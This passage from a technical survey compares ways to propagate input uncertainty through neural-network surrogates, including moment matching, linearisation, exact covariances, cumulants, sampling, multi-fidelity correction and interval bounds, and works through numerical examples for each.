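Moment matching starts from the exact mean and variance of a ReLU's output. Suppose the unit's input is $W = \mu + \sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian with density $\varphi$ and cumulative probability $\Phi$. ReLU keeps only the part where $W$ is positive, which is where $Z > -\mu/\sigma$. Over that range the constant $\mu$ contributes $\mu$ times the probability of being there, and the term $\sigma Z$ contributes $\sigma\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$. So

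$$E[\max(W,0)] = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The same kind of integral gives the average square:

$$E[\max(W,0)^2] = (\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \mu\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

For $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the output mean is $\Phi(1) + \varphi(1) = 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083$. The average squared output is $2 \times 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.925$, and subtracting $1.083^2$ leaves a variance of 0.751. Linearisation gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, because the unit is on at the input mean and linearisation does not account for the 16% of cases in which it is off. The table repeats the calculation for other input means, with the input variance fixed at 1.

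| Input mean | Linearised mean | Linearised variance | Exact mean | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.000 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.751 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.451 | 0.382 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.351 | 0.302 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.068 |

Moving the input mean from 0.1 to −0.1 hardly changes the true output, but it reduces the linearised variance from 1 to 0. For a single unit, linearisation is accurate only when the mean is at least two or three standard deviations from zero.

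For a whole network, the procedure goes layer by layer:

1. Start with the mean and covariance matrix of the input.
2. Pass them through the convolution or weight matrix, which is exact.
3. Treat the results as jointly Gaussian, and compute the mean and variance of every unit after the ReLU and the covariance of every pair.
4. Replace the true distribution with a Gaussian that has this mean and covariance, and go on to the next layer.

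Step 4 introduces the approximation, because the output of a ReLU is not Gaussian. The hard part is deriving and storing the covariances in step 3.

Tzelepis and Patras avoid them by treating every feature as independent. Their method carries an image of means and an image of variances through the network, applying the ReLU formulas above at each point. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Their printed formula for the ReLU variance has a wrong sign in front of one term. For an input mean and variance of 1, it gives 0.267 instead of the correct 0.751. The independence assumption is a larger problem because, as the earlier examples showed, it can make the final spread far too small.

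Researchers still use the shortcut on large networks because the alternatives take too much computation. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) attaches a variance to each activation in a trained network, larger where the activation is far from those seen in training. It then propagates these variances to the output using squared weights and local slopes, without storing covariances. The paper reports calibration as good as or better than competing methods on tasks from regression to language modelling.

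That result is weaker support for the propagation rule than it seems, because it tests the rule together with the uncertainty model that supplies its inputs. Kuang and Lin illustrate the problem with a deliberately wrong rule that gives $aZ$ a variance of $2a$ instead of $a^2$. If the output variance should be $s^2$, training can set $a = s^2/2$, and the wrong rule then gives exactly the right forecast. Training cannot compensate in this way for input uncertainty, because the engineer supplies $\Sigma$ from a sensor's data sheet or a tolerance, so any error in the rule carries into the calculated output uncertainty.

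### Which Gaussian is closest?

Petersen and colleagues defend linearisation on different grounds. They use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. For one ReLU with a Gaussian input, they prove that linearisation gives the Gaussian closest to the true output distribution by this measure. In the example with input mean 1 and variance 1, the linearised Gaussian is 0.159 from the true distribution, while the Gaussian with the correct mean and variance is 0.181 from it. The linearised Gaussian matches the true distribution exactly above zero and differs only in the lower tail, where ReLU sets negative inputs to zero.

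However, a network sums many units, and the best approximation for one unit can be a poor one for the sum. Take 100 independent units like the one in the example. Linearisation gives their sum a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The true mean is 108.3 and the true standard deviation is 8.7, and the sum is close to Gaussian because it has so many terms. The linearised distribution is therefore centred almost a full standard deviation too low. The mean and variance of a sum depend only on the means and covariances of its units, which is the argument for matching those.

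The paper's experiments slightly favour linearisation. Petersen and colleagues trained ten networks with four ReLU layers on Iris, a small data set of flower measurements with four inputs, and estimated the true output distributions from a million samples. The linearised outputs overlapped the true ones a little more than those of a method that approximates full moment matching and takes more computation. The test scored the methods by overlap, and the second method used approximate covariances, so the result doesn't show how exact moment matching would have done.

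They also object that moment matching shifts the mean at every layer, so the central prediction moves away from the trained network's output. Some of that shift is real, because when the input is uncertain, the average of $f(X)$ differs from $f$ at the average input, as the 1.083 in the example shows. But if the layerwise approximation is poor, the shift is just an error, and linearisation at least leaves the network's own prediction unchanged.

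Linearisation can handle a Cauchy distribution, but moment matching can't, because the distribution's tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance to match. A Cauchy distribution can describe a sensor that occasionally gives a wildly wrong reading. Its width is measured by its scale, the distance from the centre within which half the probability lies. For independent Cauchy inputs with the same scale, linearisation gives an output scale equal to the input scale times the sum of the absolute slopes. In the two-input network above, with slopes 2 and 4, an input scale of 0.1 gives an output scale of 0.6.

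### Cutting the input into smaller pieces

Linearisation is accurate when the input distribution is narrow, so another approach is to approximate a wide Gaussian by a weighted sum of narrow ones, called a Gaussian mixture, and linearise around the centre of each. For example, a Gaussian ReLU input with mean 0 and variance 1 can be replaced by two equally likely Gaussians centred at −0.8 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.6, which together have the same mean and variance. Linearising the ReLU at each centre sets the left Gaussian to zero and leaves the right one unchanged. The output then has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, against exact values of 0.399 and 0.341.

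In that case, the split happens to fall exactly on the kink. If the input mean is 1, the same split puts the pieces at 0.2 and 1.8. Both centres are on the sloping side, so the answer is still a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. More pieces would help, but someone has to decide where to put them and when to stop.

Monchot and colleagues decide when to split a Gaussian using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into another. Their algorithm also merges Gaussians to keep their number down. They prove that the estimated output distribution converges to the true one, and they report accurate output densities across many data sets and networks with a reasonable amount of computation compared with sampling.

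Splitting gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Splitting in two along each of ten directions makes 1,024 pieces, and doing so along every pixel of an image is infeasible, so the choice of direction matters a great deal. *Nonlinearity and Uncertainty Informed Moment-Matching Gaussian Mixture Splitting* (2024) compares many ways to choose it for general nonlinear functions, including a three-body dynamics problem. The best criteria combine how strongly the function bends in a direction with how uncertain the input is in that direction, because a strong bend causes little error if the input hardly varies that way.

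### Exact covariances

For moment matching without the independence shortcut, the missing ingredient was the covariance between two ReLU outputs. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, expressed it as an infinite series. If two units receive Gaussian inputs with covariance $c$, the series begins

$$\text{Cov} = s_1 s_2\, c + \tfrac{1}{2}\, q_1 q_2\, c^2 + \dots$$

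Here $s$ is the probability that a unit is on and $q$ is the density of its input at zero. The first term is what linearisation would give if it used each unit's average slope instead of the slope at the mean. For two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the first term is 0.125, the first two terms sum to 0.1449, and the exact covariance is 0.1453. The ReLU reduces the correlation from 0.5 to 0.43.

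Thompson and McCrory replaced the series with a closed formula. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two input means divided by their standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and $\rho$ for the correlation. The average product of the two outputs is

$$\sigma_1\sigma_2\Big[(ab+\rho)\,\Phi_2 + b\,\varphi(a)\,\Phi\Big(\tfrac{b-\rho a}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\Big) + a\,\varphi(b)\,\Phi\Big(\tfrac{a-\rho b}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\Big) + (1-\rho^2)\,\varphi_2\Big]$$

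where $\Phi_2$ is the probability that both units are on, and $\varphi_2$ is the joint density of two standard Gaussians with correlation $\rho$ at the point $(a,b)$. Subtracting the product of the two means gives the covariance. With one hidden layer, the inputs to the ReLUs really are Gaussian and the output is a weighted sum of the ReLUs, so its mean and variance are exact.

Thompson and McCrory checked the formula on the battery network described earlier, which has 12 hidden units. The input uncertainties come from temperature fluctuations during the electrical measurements. For 40 test cells, they compared the formula with sampling. As the number of samples rose from 1,000 to a million, the average disagreement fell by a factor of about 32 for the mean and 31 for the variance. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a thousandfold increase should reduce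 it by a factor of 31.6. Sampling error therefore accounts for essentially all of the disagreement. The test shows that the algebra is right for this network, but not whether the intervals contain the true health of the cells. They had also already removed one test sample that lay outside the range of the training data.

The exact calculation does not extend to a second layer because that layer's ReLUs receive sums of rectified Gaussians, which a mean and covariance do not fully describe. An exact answer would need the full joint distribution of these sums. Thompson and McCrory suggest applying their formulas with a Gaussian approximation at each layer, which makes the result approximate.

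Kuang and Lin derive exact covariances for ReLU, its smooth variant GeLU, and step, sine and S-shaped functions. They also cover residual layers, which add their input to their output and are common in deep convolutional networks. The variance of this sum depends on how the two parts vary together. For ReLU, the covariance between a unit's output and any other Gaussian quantity is the covariance before the ReLU times the probability that the unit is on.

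Their main test used 36 networks, each with three input distributions, for 108 cases in all. Every network had three inputs and one output, with either 5 hidden layers of 400 units or 20 layers of 100. They trained 16 of the networks, each on ten random points, and left the other 20 with random weights. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, from a Gaussian with the true mean and variance. At the largest input variance, 100, the median error of the competing methods was larger by these factors:

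| Method | Error relative to exact moment matching |
|---|---|
| Unscented transform, 1995 version | 33 |
| Linearisation | 340 |
| Unscented transform, 2002 version | 2,000 |

(The unscented transform, covered in the next section, runs the network on a few carefully placed inputs.) For small errors, this divergence grows with the square of the error in the standard deviation, so a factor of 340 corresponds to a standard deviation roughly 18 times closer to the true value. An input variance of 100 is also extreme for networks whose initial weights suit inputs of ordinary size, and there is no reason to expect linearisation to work there. But exact moment matching also beat linearisation at an input variance of 0.01, in all 32 cases where the comparison gave a finite number.

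This fits their theory, in which a tenfold reduction in the input's standard deviation shrinks the error of linearisation about a hundredfold and the error of exact moment matching about ten-thousandfold. Linearisation's error shrinks more slowly because it misses the shift in the mean that a curved function causes. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, so it covers GeLU but not ReLU.

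This method can still be arbitrarily wrong on the two-step network from the previous section. Kuang and Lin also have no formula for softmax, the central operation in attention layers. Their tests used three inputs, far fewer than an image of permeabilities would have.

The method took 88 milliseconds on the wide residual networks, while 65,536 samples took 1.79 seconds. In the time the method takes, one could draw about 3,200 samples on the wide networks or about 1,800 on the deep ones. These networks are small, and wider layers make sampling relatively faster because the formula's computation grows faster with width.

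### Keeping track of lopsidedness too

A Gaussian approximation keeps only the mean and covariance. Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center describe each layer by its cumulants, a sequence of numbers that begins with the mean and covariance and continues to higher orders. The third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, and the fourth-order ones measure how heavy the tails are. Every cumulant beyond the second is zero for a Gaussian, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from being Gaussian.

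The ReLU output with mean 1.083 and variance 0.751 has a third cumulant of 0.38. Dividing by the cube of the standard deviation gives a skewness, a scale-free measure of lopsidedness, of 0.58. If the next layer sums 100 independent units like this, the skewness of the total is only 0.058. This is why the Gaussian approximation improves in wide layers, and why a few extra cumulants can account for most of the remaining error.

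The method passes all cumulants up to a chosen order $K$ through each weight matrix and activation function. For random networks, Wu and colleagues find that the mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the number of units per layer. In narrow networks, a higher $K$ can make the estimate worse. With 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, their best versions were about 1,000 times more accurate than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. The advantage shrinks with depth, as the earlier results for four and eight layers showed. Wu and colleagues count operations instead of measuring running time because their current code spends most of its time on minor steps that they have not optimised.

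The cumulant method works especially well for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a step that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3, so that the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They gave the cumulant method and sampling the same computing budget, enough for about 5,700 samples. Once the true probability drops below one in 5,700, sampling usually finds no events and does worse than a guess of zero. The cumulant method's error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that. Estimating the chance that a stress exceeds a limit is the same kind of problem.

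Surrogates don't yet meet the conditions for these guarantees, which assume random weights, wide, fully connected layers and independent Gaussian inputs. In such networks the correlation between two different units is small, typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$ for layers of $n$ units, and Wu and colleagues note that Kuang and Lin's exact covariances would then make very little difference. For zero-mean inputs with a correlation of 1/16, typical of 256 units, the first term of the series above is within 2% of the exact covariance. At a correlation of 0.67, which two neighbouring features in a convolutional layer can easily have, the first term is 18% too low.

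Training creates this kind of structure throughout a network, and Wu and colleagues have some indirect evidence that it makes their estimates less accurate. They used the estimates in place of samples to train a small network to copy another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the reason may be that the weights were no longer random, and they name trained networks as a key open challenge.

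Size is another obstacle. With 256 units, a full table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million entries, which a compressed form reduces to tens of thousands, up to a constant factor. For a convolutional layer with 3.1 million features, even the compressed form would have around 10 trillion entries, as many as the covariance matrix, which was already too big to store.

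## When is sampling the better choice?

Sampling is the better choice when the network is fast enough to run a few hundred or a few thousand times per answer, as most surrogates are. Monte Carlo sampling means drawing many random inputs, running the model on each and summarising the outputs. It needs no derivatives or layer-specific formulas, and the samples also provide an estimate of the sampling error. Formulas are better when there is time for only a few network runs, as in a fast control loop, and in special cases such as the wide random networks on which Wu and colleagues' cumulant method outperformed sampling.

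### Drawing fields and running the network

For an uncertain field of 256 × 256 points, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a mean field $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
2. Draw a field with that covariance. Find a matrix $L$ with $LL^\top = \Sigma$, generate 65,536 independent standard Gaussian numbers $z$, and compute $\mu + Lz$.
3. Run the surrogate on the field, and repeat steps 2 and 3 $N$ times.
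4. Compute the mean, the standard deviation and the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of each output.

In step 1, a measured input needs some care, because the fields to draw are the plausible true fields given the measurement. Suppose that before the measurement the true field has mean $m$ and covariance $C$, and that the sensor adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If everything is Gaussian, the plausible fields have

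$$\text{mean} = m + C(C+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(x_{\text{obs}}-m), \qquad \text{covariance} = C - C(C+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}C$$

For a single point with $C = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the mean moves 80% of the way from $m$ to the measurement, and the variance is 0.2. Adding fresh noise to the measurement, the mistake described earlier, would instead give a mean equal to the raw measurement and a variance of 0.25.

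Step 2 works because the covariance of $Lz$ is $LL^\top$. Computing $L$ directly for the whole field would take about 94 trillion arithmetic operations, but the correlation used earlier, which depends on horizontal plus vertical distance, allows a shortcut. The covariance splits into a row part and a column part, so one can fill a 256 × 256 grid with independent Gaussians and multiply it on the left by a 256 × 256 matrix and on the right by that matrix's transpose.

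Another shortcut is the Karhunen–Loève expansion, which builds each field from the patterns that account for most of its variation, each multiplied by a random number. Tripathy and Bilionis call it the most common way to shrink such inputs, but it doesn't use the model's output, so it tends to keep more patterns than the output depends on. In *Deep convolutional encoder-decoder networks for uncertainty quantification of dynamic multiphase flow* (2018), the rock fields still need more than 100 patterns after this reduction, which is not a problem for plain sampling.

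Sampling only requires running the surrogate forwards, so the same code works for a convolutional network, a Fourier neural operator or an attention model, for which Kuang and Lin have no formula. Sampling also handles outputs that a mean and covariance do not describe, such as the highest stress anywhere in the image. One takes the maximum of each sampled output. A thousand output images of 256 × 256 points take up 262 MB, compared with 17 GB for their covariance matrix.

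### How many runs are enough?

If the output has standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $N$ samples has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt N$, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. For a Gaussian output, the relative error of the estimated standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{2(N-1)}$, which is 35% for 5 samples and 16% for 20. Heavier tails increase this error. The estimate of a failure probability $p$ has a relative error of $\sqrt{(1-p)/(pN)}$.

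| Quantity | Runs for 10% error | Runs for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (error as a share of σ) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | 51 | 5,001 |
| Failure probability of 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| Failure probability of 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |

A million runs take 17 minutes at a millisecond each. For a simulator that needs an hour per run, they would take 114 years.

Published sample counts can be higher than an application needs. In *Efficient uncertainty quantification using sequential sampling-based neural networks*, Koratikere, Leifsson and colleagues (2023) needed around a million samples for a converged mean on the Ishigami function, a standard test with three inputs. The function has a mean of 3.50 and a standard deviation of 3.72, so a million samples give a standard error of about 0.1% of the mean. A standard error of 1% would take about 11,000 samples.

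Kuang and Lin describe sampling as scaling poorly with the number of inputs, but Tripathy and Bilionis point out that its convergence does not depend on that number. The error formulas contain only $N$ and properties of the output, which supports Tripathy and Bilionis. However, more inputs make each run slower and can make the output vary more.

On wide networks, Kuang and Lin's formula takes as long to run as roughly 3,200 samples, which would give the standard deviation to within about 1.3%. The formula's error might be smaller or larger, but the user can't tell without sampling.

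### Spreading the samples more evenly

Random samples clump together and leave gaps. Latin hypercube sampling divides each input's range into $N$ equally likely slices, draws one value from every slice, and pairs up the values of different inputs at random. This estimates the average effect of each input acting alone almost exactly. The remaining error comes from inputs acting in combination, so for large $N$ the variance of the estimated mean is about the variance under random sampling times the share of the output's variance that comes from combinations.

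In the Ishigami function, an interaction between two inputs accounts for 24% of the output variance, and the rest comes from the inputs' separate effects. Latin hypercube sampling therefore needs about 240,000 runs to match the accuracy of a million random ones. The saving would be far larger for a function that is a sum of separate effects of its inputs, and almost zero for one that depends only on a product of two centred inputs.

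Quasi-random sampling uses a fixed sequence of points designed to fill the joint input space evenly. The Sobol sequence is a common choice. In every coordinate, its first 1,024 points take the values 0, 1/1024, 2/1024, up to 1023/1024, in some order. If the output is just one input, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, these points give its mean to within 0.0005, and random sampling would need about 350,000 runs to do as well.

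With quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, the error falls nearly as fast as $1/N$ for smooth functions of a few inputs, but the advantage over ordinary random sampling shrinks with hundreds of inputs or a sudden jump in the output. When the input is a random field, it helps to assign the first coordinates of the quasi-random sequence to the strongest Karhunen–Loève patterns. The usual $\sigma/\sqrt N$ no longer measures the error, so users typically estimate it by repeating the calculation with several randomly scrambled versions of the sequence and comparing the answers.

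### Using fewer directions or fewer points

The output often depends on only a few combinations of the inputs. An active subspace is the set of directions along which the output changes most. To find it, one computes the gradient $\nabla f$ at sampled inputs, averages the matrices $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$, and keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. For $f = g(x_1 + 2x_2)$, every gradient points along (1, 2), so one direction is enough.

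In *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace*, Ji, Ren and Law (2019) tried this on a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits from 784 pixels. They added independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 to pixel values between 0 and 255. For each image they computed 667 gradients, fitted a quadratic curve along the leading direction, and sampled the curve 50,000 times. The means and standard deviations closely matched those from 50,000 direct runs of the network, and they reported that the method reduced computation by two orders of magnitude.

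The 75-fold saving assumes that a gradient takes no longer than a run. A gradient usually takes two or three times as long, so the saving is smaller in practice. The comparison also favours the method, because 667 random samples would give the standard deviation to within about 3%, and the method is worthwhile only for someone who needs better accuracy than that. For most images the outputs were close to linear in the noise, so the linearised formula should do well with one gradient.

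The unscented transform uses a few inputs, called sigma points, with weights that reproduce the input's mean and covariance. It needs no gradients. *Few-sample Variational Inference of Bayesian Neural Networks with Arbitrary Nonlinearities* (2024) explains that it typically takes at least $2d+1$ points for $d$ inputs. For the ReLU with input mean 1 and variance 1, one standard choice is the three points $1-\sqrt3$, $1$ and $1+\sqrt3$, with weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. They give an output mean of 1.12 and a variance of 0.65, against exact values of 1.08 and 0.75. Linearisation gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.

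A method that needs 2n + 1 runs for n inputs takes 25 runs for 12 inputs. For a 256 × 256 image it takes 131,073, far more than random sampling needs for a 1% error in the standard deviation.

The transform can also fail without warning. Kuang and Lin take a standard Gaussian input $X$, sigma points at $-\alpha$, $0$ and $\alpha$, and the function $Y = \sin(\pi X/\alpha)$. The sine is zero at all three points, so the transform returns a variance of zero. With $\alpha = \sqrt3$, the true variance is 0.50. Even 20 random samples would show that the variance is not zero.

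### Converging on the surrogate's answer

Drawing more samples reduces the sampling error but not the surrogate's own error. Suppose the simulator's output has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, while the surrogate's mean is 10.3. The typical error in estimating the simulator's mean is 0.32 with 100 samples and 0.30 with a million. The million samples also give a narrow 95% interval of 10.3 ± 0.002, which excludes the simulator's mean.

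Koratikere and colleagues compared two networks trained to approximate the Ishigami function, each on 120 points. They spread the first network's points evenly. For the second, they started with 50 points and added 70 more, one at a time, wherever a separate network predicted the largest error. The second network gave a mean and standard deviation closer to the true values, and drawing more samples from the first could not make it as accurate.

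The surrogate's root-mean-square error limits how far its mean and standard deviation can be from the simulator's. If that error is 3% of the output's standard deviation, about 1,100 samples reduce the sampling error in the mean to the same size. As a rough rule, beyond ten times that number, effort is better spent on improving the surrogate or correcting its answer.

### Correcting the mean with a few simulator runs

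The simulator's mean equals the surrogate's mean plus the mean difference between the two. The surrogate is fast, so one can estimate the first part from a large number $M$ of runs, and use a small number $n$ of simulator runs for the second:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f(\tilde x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s(x_i)-f(x_i)\big]$$

The surrogate's mean cancels on average, so $\hat\mu$ is unbiased however poor the surrogate is. If the two sets of inputs are independent, the variance of $\hat\mu$ is $\sigma_f^2/M + \sigma_D^2/n$, where $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the simulator and the surrogate. If $\sigma_D$ is 0.2, the simulator's own standard deviation is 1, and $M$ is large enough to make the first term negligible, the variance is about $0.04/n$ instead of $1/n$. The method then needs 25 times fewer simulator runs, for example 16 instead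 of 400 for a standard error of 0.05.

Engineers call this multi-fidelity Monte Carlo, and *Modern Monte Carlo Methods for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation* (2020) traces it to work by Ng and Willcox in 2014. The method removes the effect of the residual error on the mean but does not correct the simulator discrepancy. It also applies to one input distribution at a time, so someone who needs an interval for each of a thousand sensor readings would have to run the simulator again for every reading.

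*Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) explains that a constant bias in the surrogate does no harm, because what matters is whether the two outputs rise and fall together. A surrogate that always returns three times the simulator's answer makes the formula above worse than plain sampling, since $\sigma_D$ is then 2. Multiplying the surrogate by a weight $\lambda$ in both sums fixes this, and here $\lambda = 1/3$ makes the difference exactly zero. With the best weight and a very fast surrogate, the variance is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outputs.

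Chen, Dimarco and Pareschi (2026), in *Control variates with neural surrogates for uncertainty quantification in kinetic equations*, prove that the network's error then affects only how much computation the method saves. They tested the method on a rarefied gas with 5 runs of a slow simulator and 2,500 of a network that imitates a simpler gas model. It did better than plain sampling, and training the network better improved the results. But the proof assumes that the network and the weight $\lambda$ are fixed independently of the correction runs, whereas the tests estimated $\lambda$ from those runs, which can reintroduce a little bias. Reusing training runs for the correction is a more serious mistake, because the network fits those runs unusually well, so the difference between the network and the simulator will look too small.

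### A fusion study with a very small network

In *Context-aware learning of hierarchies of low-fidelity models for multi-fidelity uncertainty quantification* (2022), Farcaş, Peherstorfer and colleagues applied the correction to the ASDEX Upgrade fusion experiment. They wanted to estimate the average growth rate of a small-scale plasma instability, which depends on 12 uncertain inputs such as temperature gradients. One simulator run took 411 seconds on 32 processor cores, and their computing budget was equivalent to 1,216 runs.

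They used 159 of those runs to train a small ReLU network with seven units in each hidden layer. They also ran a coarser-grid version of the simulator, which took about 8.5% as long as the full one and had a correlation of 0.999 with it. A few full runs correct the coarse model's mean, and a larger number of coarse runs correct the network's mean.

For a single fast model that takes a fraction $w$ of the simulator's time, the best possible error variance, relative to plain sampling with the same computing time, is

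$$\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\sqrt{w}\,\rho\Big)^2$$

With the coarse model alone this is 0.11, a ninefold gain, which agrees with the roughly tenfold gain Farcaş and colleagues measured. Their fitted accuracy curve gives $1-\rho^2$ of about 0.046 for the network, close to the 0.04 in the example above. After deducting the training runs, the network alone should give a gain of about 19, and the extended formula for both models gives about 76. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) explains that a fast model's contribution generally depends on which other models are used with it.

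Farcaş and colleagues report gains of up to two orders of magnitude. They say this cuts the time from 72 days to about four hours, but that would be a factor of 430, and the 159 training runs alone would take 18 hours. The hundredfold figure is therefore safer to quote.

They also found that, after a certain point, another simulator run is more useful in the correction than in the training set. Their network helped even though it was not accurate enough to replace the simulator. In a simpler heat-conduction test with a different kind of surrogate, the best number of training runs never exceeded 18, however large the budget, and a surrogate built from 50 runs did slightly worse.

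When the output is a whole field, *Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest* (Dai, Tchelepi and Tartakovsky, 2026) replaces $\lambda$ with a matrix. In its tests, which include a two-phase flow, the best kind of matrix depended on how many trial runs were available to estimate it. With only a handful of runs, a single number or one weight per output point is more realistic.

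### Rare failures

The correction helps much less when failures are rare. Suppose the failure probability is 1 in 10,000, and the surrogate misses a tenth of the failures and raises as many false alarms. The surrogate and the simulator then disagree on 2 inputs in 100,000. Estimating the probability to within 10% still takes about 200,000 simulator runs, a fifth as many as plain sampling. Chaudhuri and Willcox note that the relevant correlation is between the two models' classifications of inputs as safe or failed, and that it can be weak even when the outputs agree closely.

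Importance sampling is the better tool. One draws inputs from a different density $q$ that favours failures, and multiplies each result by $\pi/q$, where $\pi$ is the real input density, to undo the distortion:

$$p_f \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure at } x_i]\;\frac{\pi(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q$$

If the only input is a standard Gaussian and failure occurs when it exceeds 3.72, the failure probability is again 1 in 10,000. When $q$ is a Gaussian with the same variance centred at 3.72, about half the samples are failures. The relative variance per sample falls from about 10,000 to 4.2, so reaching an error of 10% takes about 420 runs instead of a million.

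In a real problem, nobody knows in advance where the failures are, so the surrogate is used to find likely ones. Chaudhuri and Willcox run the surrogate on many inputs, collect those it predicts will fail, and fit a Gaussian mixture to them. They then run the simulator on inputs drawn from the mixture to determine which actually fail. Errors in the surrogate make the estimate noisier but do not bias it, as long as the sampling distribution $q$ gives some probability to every input that can occur.

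That guarantee holds on average over many repetitions, but a single run can still be badly wrong. If the input in the example also caused failure below −3.72, the true probability would be 2 in 10,000. Samples centred at 3.72 would almost never reach the second region, so the method would report half the true probability with a small error estimate. A surrogate that has learned only one of two failure modes leads to the same mistake, and surrogates tend to be least accurate at extreme inputs. A common safeguard is to draw a tenth of the samples from the original density, but here it would take around 100,000 simulator runs to expect one hit in the missing region.

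## What can be said when only the limits of the inputs are known?

If an engineer knows only that each input lies between two limits, the safest way to describe the output is to give its lowest and highest values over all the allowed inputs.

A drawing might specify a length of 100 mm ± 2 mm. An inspector will reject parts outside that range, but the tolerance does not show how the lengths are distributed within it. One machine may produce parts close to 100 mm, while another with a worn tool produces only parts near 101.8 mm.

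People often assume a uniform distribution when they know only the limits, but this is a stronger assumption than it seems. Suppose ten such parts lie end to end. With independent uniform errors, the error in the total length has a standard deviation of 3.7 mm and a 95% interval of about ±7 mm. If all ten parts come from the worn tool, the error is 18 mm, an outcome to which the uniform model assigns a probability of about 1 in 4 billion. The model understates this probability mainly because it treats the errors as independent, an assumption people tend to make when they choose uniform distributions.

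The result of assuming a uniform distribution also depends on which quantity is taken to be uniform. For holes with a diameter of 10 ± 2 mm, half are narrower than 10 mm if the diameter is uniformly distributed, but 45% are if the area is.

Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend intervals when data are scarce or probabilistic assumptions are unreliable. The resulting interval allows for every input being at its worst at once, here ±20 mm, but doesn't show how likely that is.

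Finding the output's limits means minimising and maximising the surrogate over the whole box of allowed inputs. Sampling does this poorly. With independent uniform errors, the largest total error among a million random draws would typically be between 15 and 16 mm, well short of the 20 mm maximum. Sampling and numerical optimisation return only outputs that can occur, so their range can be too narrow but never too wide. Bound propagation gives a range that contains every possible output but may be too wide.

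### Interval arithmetic by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a lower and an upper limit for every feature through the network. It stores each interval as a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$. A linear layer or convolution with weights $W$ and constants $b$ gives

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so one applies it to both ends of the interval.

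In the two-unit network from the discussion of linearisation, the units receive $x_1 + 2x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2 - 1$, and the network's output is twice the first unit's output plus three times the second's. In this example both inputs lie between 0 and 2, so each has centre 1 and radius 1.

- The first unit's input has centre 3 and radius 1 + 2 = 3, so it lies in [0, 6]. ReLU leaves this unchanged.
- The second unit's input has centre −1 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so it lies in [−3, 1]. ReLU turns this into [0, 1].
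- The output therefore lies between 0 and 2 × 6 + 3 × 1 = 15.

The true maximum is 12. The first unit reaches 6 only when $x_2 = 2$, and the second reaches 1 only when $x_2 = 0$, but IBP adds the two maxima as if the same input could produce both.

This is the dependency problem, and the simplest case is $x - x$ for $x$ in [0, 1]. The answer is always 0, but interval subtraction gives [−1, 1] because it ignores the fact that both terms are the same number. It gets the lower limit by subtracting the second term's highest value from the first term's lowest, and the upper limit by doing the reverse. Treating correlated features as independent Gaussians is a similar mistake, but it can make the spread too small. Apart from rounding, IBP's intervals can be too wide but not too narrow.

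The excess can grow with every layer. For example, if a layer rotates a pair of features by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around a rotated square is 1.41 times as wide as the square. Ten such layers make the interval 32 times as wide, although the true set after ten rotations is the original square.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes only two forward passes through the network (*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, 2019). Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues found that its bounds can be quite weak for ordinary networks, but that including them in the training loss can make them tight (*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, 2018).

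### Straight lines instead of boxes

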